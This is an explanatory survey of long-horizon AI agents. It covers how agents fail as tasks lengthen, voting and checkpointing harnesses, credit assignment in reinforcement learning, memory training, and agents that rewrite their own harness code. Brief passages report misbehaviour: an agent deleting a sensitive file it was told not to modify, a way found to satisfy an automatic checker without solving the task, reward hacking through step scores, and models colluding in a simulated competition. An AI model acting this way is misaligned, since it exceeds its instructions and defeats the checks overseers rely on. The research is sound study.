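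Reasoning also increased how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not do more than six. With it, GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 did 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120. These scores are for 2025 models on an artificial task, and current models probably do much better. The advantage of reasoning is more likely to persist than the specific scores.

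### Failures that grow with length

In realistic tasks, an agent's mistakes affect its later work through the environment as well as through the context. Even an agent that reasons afresh on every turn will go wrong if it builds on a faulty file it wrote an hour ago.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gradually lengthened tasks to see where agents fail. They either inserted necessary steps into a task, such as extra permission checks, or combined several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 working with websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

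Success held up fairly well at first and then dropped sharply. It collapsed after very few extensions on web tasks but lasted longer on operating-system and database tasks. A $p^n$ curve would instead fall fastest at the start and then flatten out. The agents may have become less reliable as tasks grew, but the comparison is rough because the study counts subtasks, and each added subtask can require several steps and extra coordination.

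The study sorts failures into seven types. Four of them also occur in short tasks: missing a change in the environment, misreading the instruction, making a false assumption and planning badly. The other three occur mainly in long ones:

- Ignoring earlier information that is still in the context. One agent, told not to modify sensitive system files, later ran a script that deleted one. Wang and colleagues call this "catastrophic forgetting", though nothing happens to the model's weights.
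- Building on earlier errors. In one example, an agent leaves deleted records in an intermediate table, and every later analysis that uses the table gives inflated results.
- Losing information that no longer fits in the context or that memory fails to retrieve.

Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer, and that larger models alone are unlikely to fix this. Their failure categories are useful, but the evidence for the shift toward planning and memory failures is weaker, because the main breakdown is by domain, not by task length. A language model labeled the failures, and the researchers checked its labels against one person's on 40 runs, where the two agreed well.

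### A simulated year in business

Long simulations test whether these problems appear when an agent has thousands of decisions to make. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It has to set prices, manage stock and deal with late deliveries, refund requests and dishonest suppliers (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. According to *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026), a run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks in the same list.

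Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, and according to Epoch AI, even the top models earn only a small fraction of what a skilled person could. In a competitive version in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 finished with a higher average balance, $11,182, than GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026)). This result isn't comparable with the $63,000 because price competition lowers everyone's earnings.

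*MerchantBench*, a similar simulation of an online shop, directly compared models with people. Some consequences of a decision appear only when an order goes wrong later, so the agent has to follow individual orders and revisit earlier choices. The best of eight models ended the year with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. A low balance can result from poor business sense as well as lost coherence, so neither benchmark measures coherence alone.

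A run of Vending-Bench 2 produces many millions of tokens, far more than a context window can hold. But in the original Vending-Bench study in 2025, Andon Labs found no clear correlation between when agents broke down and when their context windows filled up. Sinha and colleagues' test also suggests that performance can decline before the window is full, since accuracy fell within 100 very short turns. A larger window would therefore not be enough to keep an agent coherent for a year.

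### Ways to restore coherence

#### Checks after each step

An error that would have made the whole task fail can cause only a short delay if a check catches it. For example, a coding agent that runs the tests after every edit will find many mistakes while they are still easy to undo.

As with plans, having the same model check its own work is not enough, and Chen and colleagues stress the need for outside evidence. Errors must also become visible early. A test can catch a broken function within seconds, but there may be no test for the missing filter in the database example, and a shopkeeper may not learn for weeks that a supplier was a bad choice. Finally, the agent must be able to undo the step, or the check has to come before the action.

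#### Splitting and voting

When no outside check exists, a harness can compare several answers to the same small question. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. An agent with 99.9% accuracy per move would almost certainly fail within the first 10,000.

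Their system, MAKER, makes a separate model call for every move:

1. The call receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no other history.
2. The model returns the next move and the resulting position.
3. The harness discards replies that are too long or in the wrong format, since these are more often wrong.
4. The harness collects more replies until one answer leads every other by $k$ votes. That answer becomes the input for the next move.

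If each reply is correct with probability $p$ and, in the worst case, all the wrong replies agree with each other, the chance of completing $n$ moves without an error is

$$P_{\text{full}} = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-n}.$$

With $p = 0.999$ and a million moves, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of success and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so total cost grows in proportion to $n \ln n$. With a lead of three, MAKER solved the puzzle without error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training.

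Voting would require much more computation if each call had to produce several moves, because long answers rarely match exactly. This may be why Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority votes on turns with many additions.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If the model makes the same wrong move every time it is given a particular position, voting will select that move. Discarding suspicious replies reduced these shared errors, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

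Few tasks suit this method as well as the Tower of Hanoi. The designers must know how to divide the work into small steps, and each step must depend only on a short description of the current state. The right answer must be more common than any particular wrong one, and the harness must detect when two answers are the same. The prompt for the puzzle also supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested whether the system could carry out a plan, not find one. Most software projects fail several of these conditions. Two correct patches can look very different, and the next edit may depend on any file in the repository. Voting could still help with parts of this work, such as extracting the same fields from thousands of invoices. It also works for actions that the agent can't undo, since the vote comes before the action.

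#### Restarting from saved state

A harness can limit the damage from an error by saving the agent's progress and returning to the last good point. An agent with 99% accuracy per step would complete a task of about 690 steps in about one of every 1,000 attempts. If the harness can save and verify the state every 69 steps, each of the ten segments would take two attempts on average, or about 20 short attempts in total. A restart can also clear old mistakes out of the context, which should reduce self-conditioning.

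*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spent ten days reproducing a published result in reinforcement learning, while a person checked in once a day. Its context was reset 47 times. After each reset, the agent read its latest checkpoint, the person's standing decisions, the plan, a list of open questions and the records of current experiments. If the running log was newer than the checkpoint, the log took precedence.

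Separate model sessions with no conversation history reviewed the plan and the evidence at fixed points. Their 30 reviews produced seven critical findings, including a way to satisfy an automatic checker without solving the task. The agent also referred 25 questions to the person. The agent reproduced the published result, but it is unclear which of these measures were necessary because this was a single project without a comparison run.

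An agent needs a saved state to restart safely, and that state must be short enough to read and complete enough to continue from. Errors in the checkpoint will survive every restart, as errors in a compaction summary do, so a person or program has to verify the checkpoint. A full return to the earlier point also requires that the agent's later actions can be undone. A harness can restore yesterday's code, but if the agent has since emailed a customer, the restored state has to include that fact.

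## Credit assignment: learning which step mattered

An agent that returns to a checkpoint can recover from an error without learning to avoid it next time. For lasting improvement, developers train the model on the outcomes of its own attempts. The main difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which of many actions caused the final success or failure. If a coding agent takes 60 turns to fix a bug and the tests pass, the result doesn't show which turns were responsible.

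### Reinforcement learning from outcomes

In reinforcement learning on agent tasks, the model usually attempts each task several times. Training compares the scores and makes the actions in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. It does this by changing the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

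Here $J$ is the expected reward and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The advantage $A_t$ estimates how much better the action turned out than expected. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, gets the advantage by comparing attempts with each other. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_G$, attempt $i$ has the advantage

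$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}.$$

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a bug fix, and two succeed. A success earns 1 and a failure 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failure has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$.

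Every step of an attempt gets the same value. If the agent opened an irrelevant file before finding the bug in one of the successful attempts, opening that file gets +1.73, just like the edit that fixed the bug. If the agent found the right function and then broke it in a failed attempt, every step gets −0.58, including finding the function.

These errors partly cancel over many attempts. If all eight attempts open the irrelevant file once, the updates for that step add up to about zero ($2 \times 1.73 - 6 \times 0.58$). The correct edit appears mostly in successes, so its probability rises. GRPO's credit is therefore roughly right on average, but so noisy that the model needs many attempts to learn from it.

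### Why long tasks make this harder

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, compares the length of typical training tasks. A primary-school maths problem takes one turn and 200 to 800 tokens. In one set of coding tasks, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

In a simple model where $n$ independent decisions contribute equally to the outcome, each explains at most $1/n$ of the variation in the reward. The number of attempts needed to measure the effect of one decision then grows roughly in proportion to $n$. The length of each attempt also grows roughly in proportion to $n$, so the total number of steps grows with about $n^2$. Going from 10 decisions to 100 would require about ten times as many attempts and 100 times as many steps.

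Real tasks don't follow this rule exactly. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is about 100 times worse over 100 turns than over one, but later cautions that no multiplier based on length alone holds in general. The caution is justified because steps rarely matter equally. The choice of a debugging strategy may determine whether the attempt succeeds, while most other steps are routine.

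Noisy credit can also reinforce bad habits. Zhang describes experiments in which agents trained only on final outcomes began to repeat the same tool calls. The researchers called this the "echo trap" and attributed it to a training signal too noisy to separate useful exploration from repetition.

### The dispute over information efficiency

A pass-or-fail result carries little information, however long the attempt was. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the result carries

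$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.81 bits at 25% and only 0.08 bits at 1%. The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula, so a week-long attempt can provide no more than one bit.

Ord compared this with pretraining in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimated that each token of pretraining text provides at most 16 bits at the start of training and about 3 bits for most of it. An attempt at a hard reasoning problem took more than 10,000 tokens, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For the longest agent tasks of 2025, he guessed that each attempt took a million output tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token.

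Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some information is much more valuable than the rest. Scores for partial success could also raise the limit. He suggests that reinforcement learning has nonetheless worked so well because it makes models very good at the tasks developers choose, though it brings fewer unexpected abilities than pretraining did.

Patel adds in *bits per sample* that learning whether a guess was right compares worst with seeing the answer when the model is weak. Suppose the correct answer is a single token to which the model gives a probability of 1 in 100,000. Seeing the answer provides 16.6 bits, while learning whether a guess was right provides about 0.0002 bits on average. The two methods provide the same amount of information when the model is right half the time. Patel argues that a model spends most of its training far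 below that success rate, because each tenfold improvement takes a similar amount of computation.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an explicitly speculative reply, accepts the calculation but not the conclusion that reinforcement learning should be inefficient. In practice, reinforcement learning often brings large gains within a few hundred updates, and sometimes within ten. The reply suggests that most information in pretraining is irrelevant to the task, such as the exact wording of a sentence, whereas the reward measures success at the task itself. As evidence, it cites the finding that training a model to predict the text of its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though such training gives feedback on every token.

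This evidence is suggestive, but the comparison is confounded because reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts that the other method discards. The reply also describes the reward as all signal, which overstates its quality on long tasks. A reward can measure the right goal and still raise the probability of every useless step in a successful attempt. Bits per token are therefore a poor guide to how much a model will improve, but the limit of one bit per attempt is a good reason to look for more detailed feedback.

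### Ways to find the steps that mattered

#### Scoring intermediate steps

A process reward model gives each step its own score. In mathematics, developers can produce the training labels automatically by sampling several continuations from each step and counting how many reach the right answer. Doing the same for an agent takes a lot of time and compute, because every continuation has to run in the environment. Some steps can be checked more easily, for example by testing whether a piece of code runs, and a judge model can score the rest. Zhang cites a method that used a judge in this way and improved the pass rate on τ-bench by more than 6% over other reinforcement learning methods.

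Scoring each step requires being able to tell whether it was good before the task is over. This is often difficult in agent tasks, since the value of a search query depends on what the search returns. Step scores also create new opportunities for reward hacking, because a model may learn to produce many safe-looking steps that add up to a high total without solving the problem. One remedy is to judge an attempt by the lowest score among its remaining steps instead of the sum.

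Researchers may not notice such problems if they evaluate the trained agent with similar step scores. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen and colleagues warn that training and evaluation can use the same mistaken definition of progress.

#### Learned value estimates

Another approach is to train a second model, called a critic, to estimate the value $V(s)$ of a situation. With a pass-or-fail reward, this is the chance of succeeding from there. If we ignore discounting, the credit for a step is the change in value, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. Suppose the critic estimates a coding agent's chance of success at 30% before the agent finds the faulty function and 60% afterwards. Finding the function gets a credit of +0.30, and opening an irrelevant file gets none because it leaves the chance unchanged.

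This works only if the critic's estimates are accurate. The critic is often as large as the agent's model, so it takes a lot of memory, and *GraphHCA* (2026) notes that training it can be unstable. GRPO became popular partly because it needs no critic.

#### Comparing actions from the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, describe GiGPO, which adds a comparison between individual steps to GRPO. Several attempts at one task often pass through the same state, such as the same web page. GiGPO finds these repeated states after the attempts are over, groups the actions taken from each, and compares what followed. The total advantage of an action is

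$$A = A^E + \omega A^S,$$

where $A^E$ is the GRPO advantage of the whole attempt, $A^S$ is the action's advantage over others from the same state, and $\omega$ is a weight, set to 1 in the experiments.

For example, in one attempt at a task in WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent opens the second product in the search results, sees that it is wrong, goes back, then opens the first product and buys it, which is correct. In another attempt, it clicks "next page" from the same search results and never finds the product.

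GiGPO discounts the final reward for each step that separates it from the action. With a discount factor of 0.95, opening the first product is worth 0.95, opening the second is worth $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$, and clicking "next page" is worth 0. The mean is 0.60, so the three actions have advantages of about +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60 before any scaling. The ranking is right, but opening the second product, which was the wrong one, still gets positive credit because the agent recovered. It would take more attempts to show that this was a mistake.

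GiGPO assumes that states recur and that software can recognise them. In ALFWorld, the household game, more than 65% of states recurred within a group. A coding agent's state changes with every edit, so exact matches are probably much rarer. If no states match, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. Two pages can also match when the agent's history differs, for example in whether it has already rejected the second product.

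#### Hindsight analysis

A model can also reassess its actions once it knows how the attempt ended. The underlying theory multiplies the credit for action $a_t$ by the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{h(a_t \mid s_t, \text{outcome})}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $h$ is the probability of the action given the outcome. If knowing that the attempt succeeded makes an action more probable, the action probably contributed to the success.

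Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, estimate this ratio with the agent's own model in a method called HCAPO:

1. After a success, they add the outcome to the model's input.
2. The model computes how probable each of its earlier actions now seems, without writing any new text.
3. They divide each probability by the average over the attempt. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.7 and the ratios are about 1.29, 1.29 and 0.43.
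4. They use the ratios to adjust the GRPO advantages, but never lower the advantage of a step in a successful attempt.

The method assumes the model can recognise useful steps once it knows the outcome, which small models may do poorly. Replacing $\pi$ with an average also introduces an error. Clicking "buy" on the right product is highly probable whether or not the model knows the outcome, so its true ratio is about 1. HCAPO would still give it a high ratio because the action is easy to predict. *GraphHCA* likewise identifies estimating $h$ as the practical difficulty with hindsight methods.

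#### Results

The table shows success rates, in percent, for two sizes of Qwen2.5. The critic results come from PPO, an older training algorithm.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| PPO with a critic | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |

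GiGPO and HCAPO improved on GRPO by 7 to 14 points in every setting. The critic helped the larger model slightly and hurt the smaller one. Most differences between GiGPO and HCAPO are no larger than the variation across the three training runs. A version of GiGPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation scored higher than HCAPO on WebShop with the 7B model, reaching 75.2%.

Both methods add little training time. GiGPO added about half a second to each six-minute training round, and the hindsight step took 8.3% of HCAPO's training time. HCAPO also shortened the average WebShop attempt to about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO, so it probably discouraged useless steps. But an ALFWorld attempt has at most 50 steps, and the results don't show how well either method would work on tasks that take hundreds of steps.

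A higher success rate also doesn't prove that a method identified the right steps. The most direct test is to restore the exact state before a step, try the original action and an alternative several times each, and compare the average outcomes. Zhang shows that this gives an unbiased estimate if everything after the step follows the same procedure. A text log alone may not be enough to tell whether a step helped or hurt, because the outcome can depend on something missing from the log, such as the contents of a database. Researchers can restore the state in a sandbox, but often can't in live use.

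### Was the record badly written, badly retrieved or badly used?

When an agent has several parts, credit assignment also has to identify which part caused a failure. Suppose a user tells a coding agent that the test database has moved to a new port, and weeks later the agent tries the old one. It may never have recorded the change, recorded it but retrieved an older note, or had the right note in its context and ignored it. A single reward for the failed task would lower the probability of the agent's decisions about what to record, what to retrieve and which port to try, including any that were correct.

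Hsu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Organize then Retrieve*, avoid this by training memory writing and retrieval separately. In their system, HORMA, one model files notes in folders, with links to the original records. A second model searches the folders with ordinary commands and passes the relevant text to the agent.

The writing model learns through new instructions while its weights stay fixed. Hsu and colleagues run tasks once with the full history and once with the managed memory. If only the full history leads to success, the memory probably lost something, and if only the managed memory does, it probably filtered out a distraction. A language model explains each difference, and the explanations become new instructions, called skills, for organising notes. After four rounds on LongMemEval, the model had 63 skills.

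The retrieval model learns through GRPO, but its reward doesn't depend on whether the agent succeeds. If $C$ is the retrieved text and $E$ the evidence needed for the task, the reward is

$$J(C, E) = \frac{|C \cap E|}{|C \cup E|}.$$

An agent that retrieves both necessary notes and two irrelevant ones earns $2/4 = 0.5$. If it retrieves only the two necessary notes, it earns 1, even if it then answers the question wrongly.

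The table shows the effect of each kind of training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the memory and carried out the tasks in every row. The ALFWorld figures are success rates, and the others are scores from a judge model.

| Retrieval model | Writing skills | Retrieval training | ALFWorld | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | No | No | 35.8 | 27.0 | 30.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Yes | No | 40.3 | 32.6 | 40.6 |
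| Qwen 3.5 4B | Yes | Yes | 64.9 | 42.2 | 58.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | 51.5 | 42.2 | 43.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | No | 73.9 | 51.6 | 55.9 |

Training the small retrieval model added 10 to 25 points. The model trained only on LoCoMo conversations but improved on the other two benchmarks as well, so it seems to have learned a general skill. On ALFWorld, the writing skills added 22.4 points with Claude as the retrieval model but only 4.5 with the untrained Qwen model, because better notes help much more when the agent can find them.

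Good retrieval also can't make up for badly organised notes. When the small Qwen model wrote the memory, replacing the retrieval model with Claude helped only marginally.

The separation isn't complete, because a failure with managed memory can also come from a search that missed a well-written note. Hsu and colleagues didn't compare their method with training both parts of the same system together, so their results don't show that separate training is better. The retrieval reward requires labels for the evidence behind each answer, which benchmarks provide but ordinary work rarely does.

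Other researchers keep the parts together and try to divide the credit between them. Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-R2*, point out that GRPO's comparison becomes unfair once attempts have written different memories. An attempt may do well in its tenth session only because it inherited better notes from the first nine. They therefore choose sessions at random and, for each one, restore a saved memory, rerun only that session several times and compare the results. This is much easier than restoring a whole environment because the memory is just data.

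Yan and colleagues also reward the memory that remains at the end, because rerunning one session can't show whether a later session will overwrite a useful note. They keep the model that answers questions fixed during training, so that changes in its ability don't affect the credit for writing memory.

*Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System* (2026) generates several memories from one history, several summaries from each memory and several answers from each summary. The credit for a memory is the average reward of all the answers that follow from it, minus a penalty for length. With three options at each stage, this takes 27 answers per question. *All-in-One Memory* (2026) instead trains writing and retrieval together, using a reward model that scores each memory action directly. This needs no branching, but it makes the training depend on how accurate those scores are.

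### What pretraining contributes

Pretraining gives feedback on every token, but only on how well the model predicted the text. If a programmer's log records an hour of fruitless searching followed by a one-line fix, learning to predict the log makes both the searching and the fix more likely. Patel also notes in *bits per sample* that even when the data contains instructions for a task, it lacks the reasoning a model would need to correct its own mistakes. Pretraining can still help indirectly, because a model that has read many explanations of why projects failed should be better at judging its own steps in hindsight.

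A better starting model helps reinforcement learning mainly by making success more frequent. If all eight attempts in a GRPO group fail, every reward equals the group mean and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time produces at least one success in only 0.8% of groups. At a success rate of 1%, 7.7% of groups contain a success, and at 10%, 57% do. A better starting model can therefore learn from many more groups, although the reward still doesn't show which step mattered.

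Ordinary web text contains few examples of agents at work. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, developers therefore add mid-training before reinforcement learning, teaching the model to predict text that resembles the behaviour they want. They can also start with shorter tasks. Yan and colleagues trained their memory agent on up to 8 sessions, then 16, then 32, because early mistakes would otherwise spread through later sessions and make the cause of a failure harder to find.

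## Self-modification: agents that change their own harness

In reinforcement learning, developers write the procedure that changes the agent, but an agent can also make lasting changes to itself. Coding agents are well suited to this because their harness is itself code. If an agent keeps failing because its file viewer shows too much text, it can rewrite the viewer and use the new version from then on.

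Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, define self-improvement as an operation, started by the agent, that turns its weights and harness $(\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$ into $(\theta_{t+1}, \Sigma_{t+1})$. The change can go more or less deep:

- Notes and prompts: the agent adds a line to its standing instructions, such as how to run the tests. A bad line is easy to delete.
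- Tools and skills: the agent writes a script that resets the test database and keeps it for later tasks.
- Harness code: the agent edits the program that runs it, for example the part that trims old output. A bug here can stop the next version from working at all.
- Weights: the agent trains a model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out post-training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly loose prompt. Strictly speaking, it changed a sibling and not itself.

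Ren and colleagues consider changes to an agent's harness faster and easier to reverse than changes to its weights, but less stable. Most experiments so far have changed only the harness.

### From proof to experiment

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003 as an ideal form of self-modification. As *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the machine works on its task while searching for a formal proof that a particular rewrite of its own code would increase its expected utility. The calculation includes the time and resources the search uses. The machine changes its code only when it finds such a proof.

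Nobody can supply such proofs for an agent built on a language model. A tool that runs tests may help one agent and confuse another, depending on how its model was trained. Current systems therefore make a change, run the new version on a set of tasks and check its score. This tests the change only on those tasks, not in every situation that a proof's assumptions would allow.

Self-modifying programs are older than language models. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO generated, changed and tested its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues note that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. Coding benchmarks now automate some of that work.

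### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system in which coding agents edit their own Python code while the model stays fixed. The first agent has two tools: a command line, and an editor that can only show or replace whole files. On SWE-bench Verified, the system repeats these steps 80 times:

1. It chooses a parent from an archive of agents. High scores and few working children make an agent a more likely choice, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
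2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent receives the proposal as a coding task and edits its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

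The last step lets the search reach better agents through worse ones. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a method that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

Success rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. The evolved agents could view files by line and replace single strings. They also made several attempts at a task and used another model call to pick the best. SWE-agent's designers had already built a file viewer with similar limits by hand, so some of what the search found was already known to be good practice. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and, according to Zhang and colleagues, had significant API costs.

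Two further experiments each removed one part of the system. In the first, the original agent made all the edits, and scores rose early but soon levelled off. In the second, the system had no archive and always built on the latest working version, so one bad edit made later progress harder. Both versions ended below the full system on both benchmarks. The first experiment is more important because it suggests that agents that got better at coding also got better at improving agents.

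The evolved harness also helped models that weren't used in the search. Zhang and colleagues ran the search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then tested the evolved harness with two other models on 200 tasks. Compared with the original harness, it raised the success rate from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini and from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is probably due to a low baseline, since that model did no better in the original harness than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had.

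Transfer between benchmarks was uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original agent.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin system relies on high-scoring agents having good descendants. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing the scores that guided the search with the best result among each agent's descendants. The correlation was only 0.285 on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified and 0.383 on Polyglot.

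Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges a potential parent by its clade, which is the agent together with all its descendants. If $n^C_{\text{s}}$ and $n^C_{\text{f}}$ are the numbers of tasks that members of the clade have solved and failed, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{CMP}} = \frac{n^C_{\text{s}}}{n^C_{\text{s}} + n^C_{\text{f}}}.$$

CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity. Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its two children solve 3 of 10 each, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its children solve 6 and 8. The Darwin system would favour A for its higher score, but the Huxley system would favour B because B's clade, meaning B and its descendants, has solved 60% of its tasks, compared with 40% for A's. This estimate correlated much better with the later results of descendants, at 0.778 and 0.626, after the researchers excluded the test results that would have revealed the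 answer.

The Huxley system also separates testing from editing. The Darwin system tests each new agent on a whole batch of tasks as soon as it creates it, even if the agent fails the early ones. The Huxley system runs one task at a time, mostly with agents that look promising, and creates a new agent whenever $N^{0.6}$ is at least the number of existing agents, where $N$ is the number of tests so far. It would have about 24 agents after 200 tests and about 55 after 800.

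With 800 tests each, the Huxley system reached 56.7% on the SWE-bench subset and the Darwin system reached 53.3%, both starting from 40%. On Polyglot, the Huxley system reached 30.5% and the Darwin system 27.1%. Each lead is only two tasks, which is weak evidence that the Huxley system finds better agents. The Huxley system had a clearer advantage in computing time, using 517 CPU-hours on SWE-bench against the Darwin system's 1,231, and 347 on Polyglot against 2,385, partly because it can test and edit many agents in parallel.

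A larger run used 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and raised GPT-5 mini's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that the search had not used, the evolved agent scored 40.1%, up from 34.8% before the search. This roughly matched the human-designed SWE-agent, which scored 39.6% with the same model, one task fewer.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew the true value of every clade could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that finding proofs uses no resources. The result supports estimating clade value, but gives no guarantee for estimates based on a few dozen tests.

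### Comparing failures before each edit

In both systems, a parent usually bases its edit on one failed attempt. If the agent ran out of time on that task, it can't easily tell whether its harness is slow in general or the task was unusual. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, keep Huxley's method of choosing parents but give the parent more evidence. Besides edits based on one failure, their system has two new kinds:

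- The parent compares its attempts at two different tasks. If it ran out of time on both, the harness is a more likely cause.
- A failing agent compares its attempt with that of an agent from another branch of the archive on the same task. If the other agent solved the task by running only the relevant tests, the failing agent can write its own version of that behaviour. It doesn't copy the other agent's code.

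The system picks at random among the kinds of edit for which the archive has evidence. It also favours test tasks that some agent has already failed, so that more agents attempt the same tasks and can be usefully compared. Another 2026 system, Group-Evolving Agents, similarly shares experience by pooling the logs and code changes of two parents before deciding on an edit, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026).

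Liu and colleagues explain the benefit of comparing failures with a simple model in which each task requires several capabilities. Suppose two failed tasks each depend on five capabilities and have two in common. If the same defect caused both failures, the agent has to examine only the two shared capabilities instead of five. This advantage disappears if the failures had different causes, and the comparison could then point to the wrong part of the harness.

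The table compares the percentages of tasks solved for the Mendel and Huxley systems after 200 tests and 24 edits each. Both used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the model during the search.

| Test | Original harness | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified subset | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| The same, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0 | 60.0 | 66.7 |
| The same, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0 | 70.0 | 75.0 |
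| Polyglot subset | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 |
| Polyglot harness on SWE-bench Pro | 16.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| Polyglot harness on SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7 | 43.3 | 55.0 |

The Mendel system did better in all six rows, but its lead in the first row is only three tasks out of 60. The rows also aren't independent tests, because each system produced only two harnesses, one from SWE-bench and one from Polyglot. The transfer results show that the Mendel harness from Polyglot is useful beyond Polyglot. To show that the method reliably finds better harnesses, researchers would need to repeat the whole search many times, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their resources allowed few repetitions.

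The ablations give another reason for caution. On Polyglot, the Mendel system scored 79.7% without comparisons across tasks and 74.6% without comparisons across branches. The Huxley system, which has neither, scored 77.9%. Each kind of comparison alone therefore brought little or no benefit, yet the two together added about 15 points. They may depend on each other, or the full system may have had a lucky run.

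### How luck inflates the winner's score

All these systems pick the best of many agents using noisy tests. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, its score on 60 tasks has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/60}$, or about 6.5 percentage points. If a search produces 80 such agents with independent errors, the best score will be about 2.4 standard errors too high on average, or 16 points. A search that improved nothing could therefore produce a top score of about 66%.

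The real effect is usually smaller because agents in one search attempt the same tasks, and every agent may solve the easiest and fail the hardest, which leaves less room for luck. The effect can still be large. The best Darwin agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent, which was not selected for its score, scored 14.0% and 14.2%. Testing on the full benchmark reduced the apparent gain from 24 points to 16.5.

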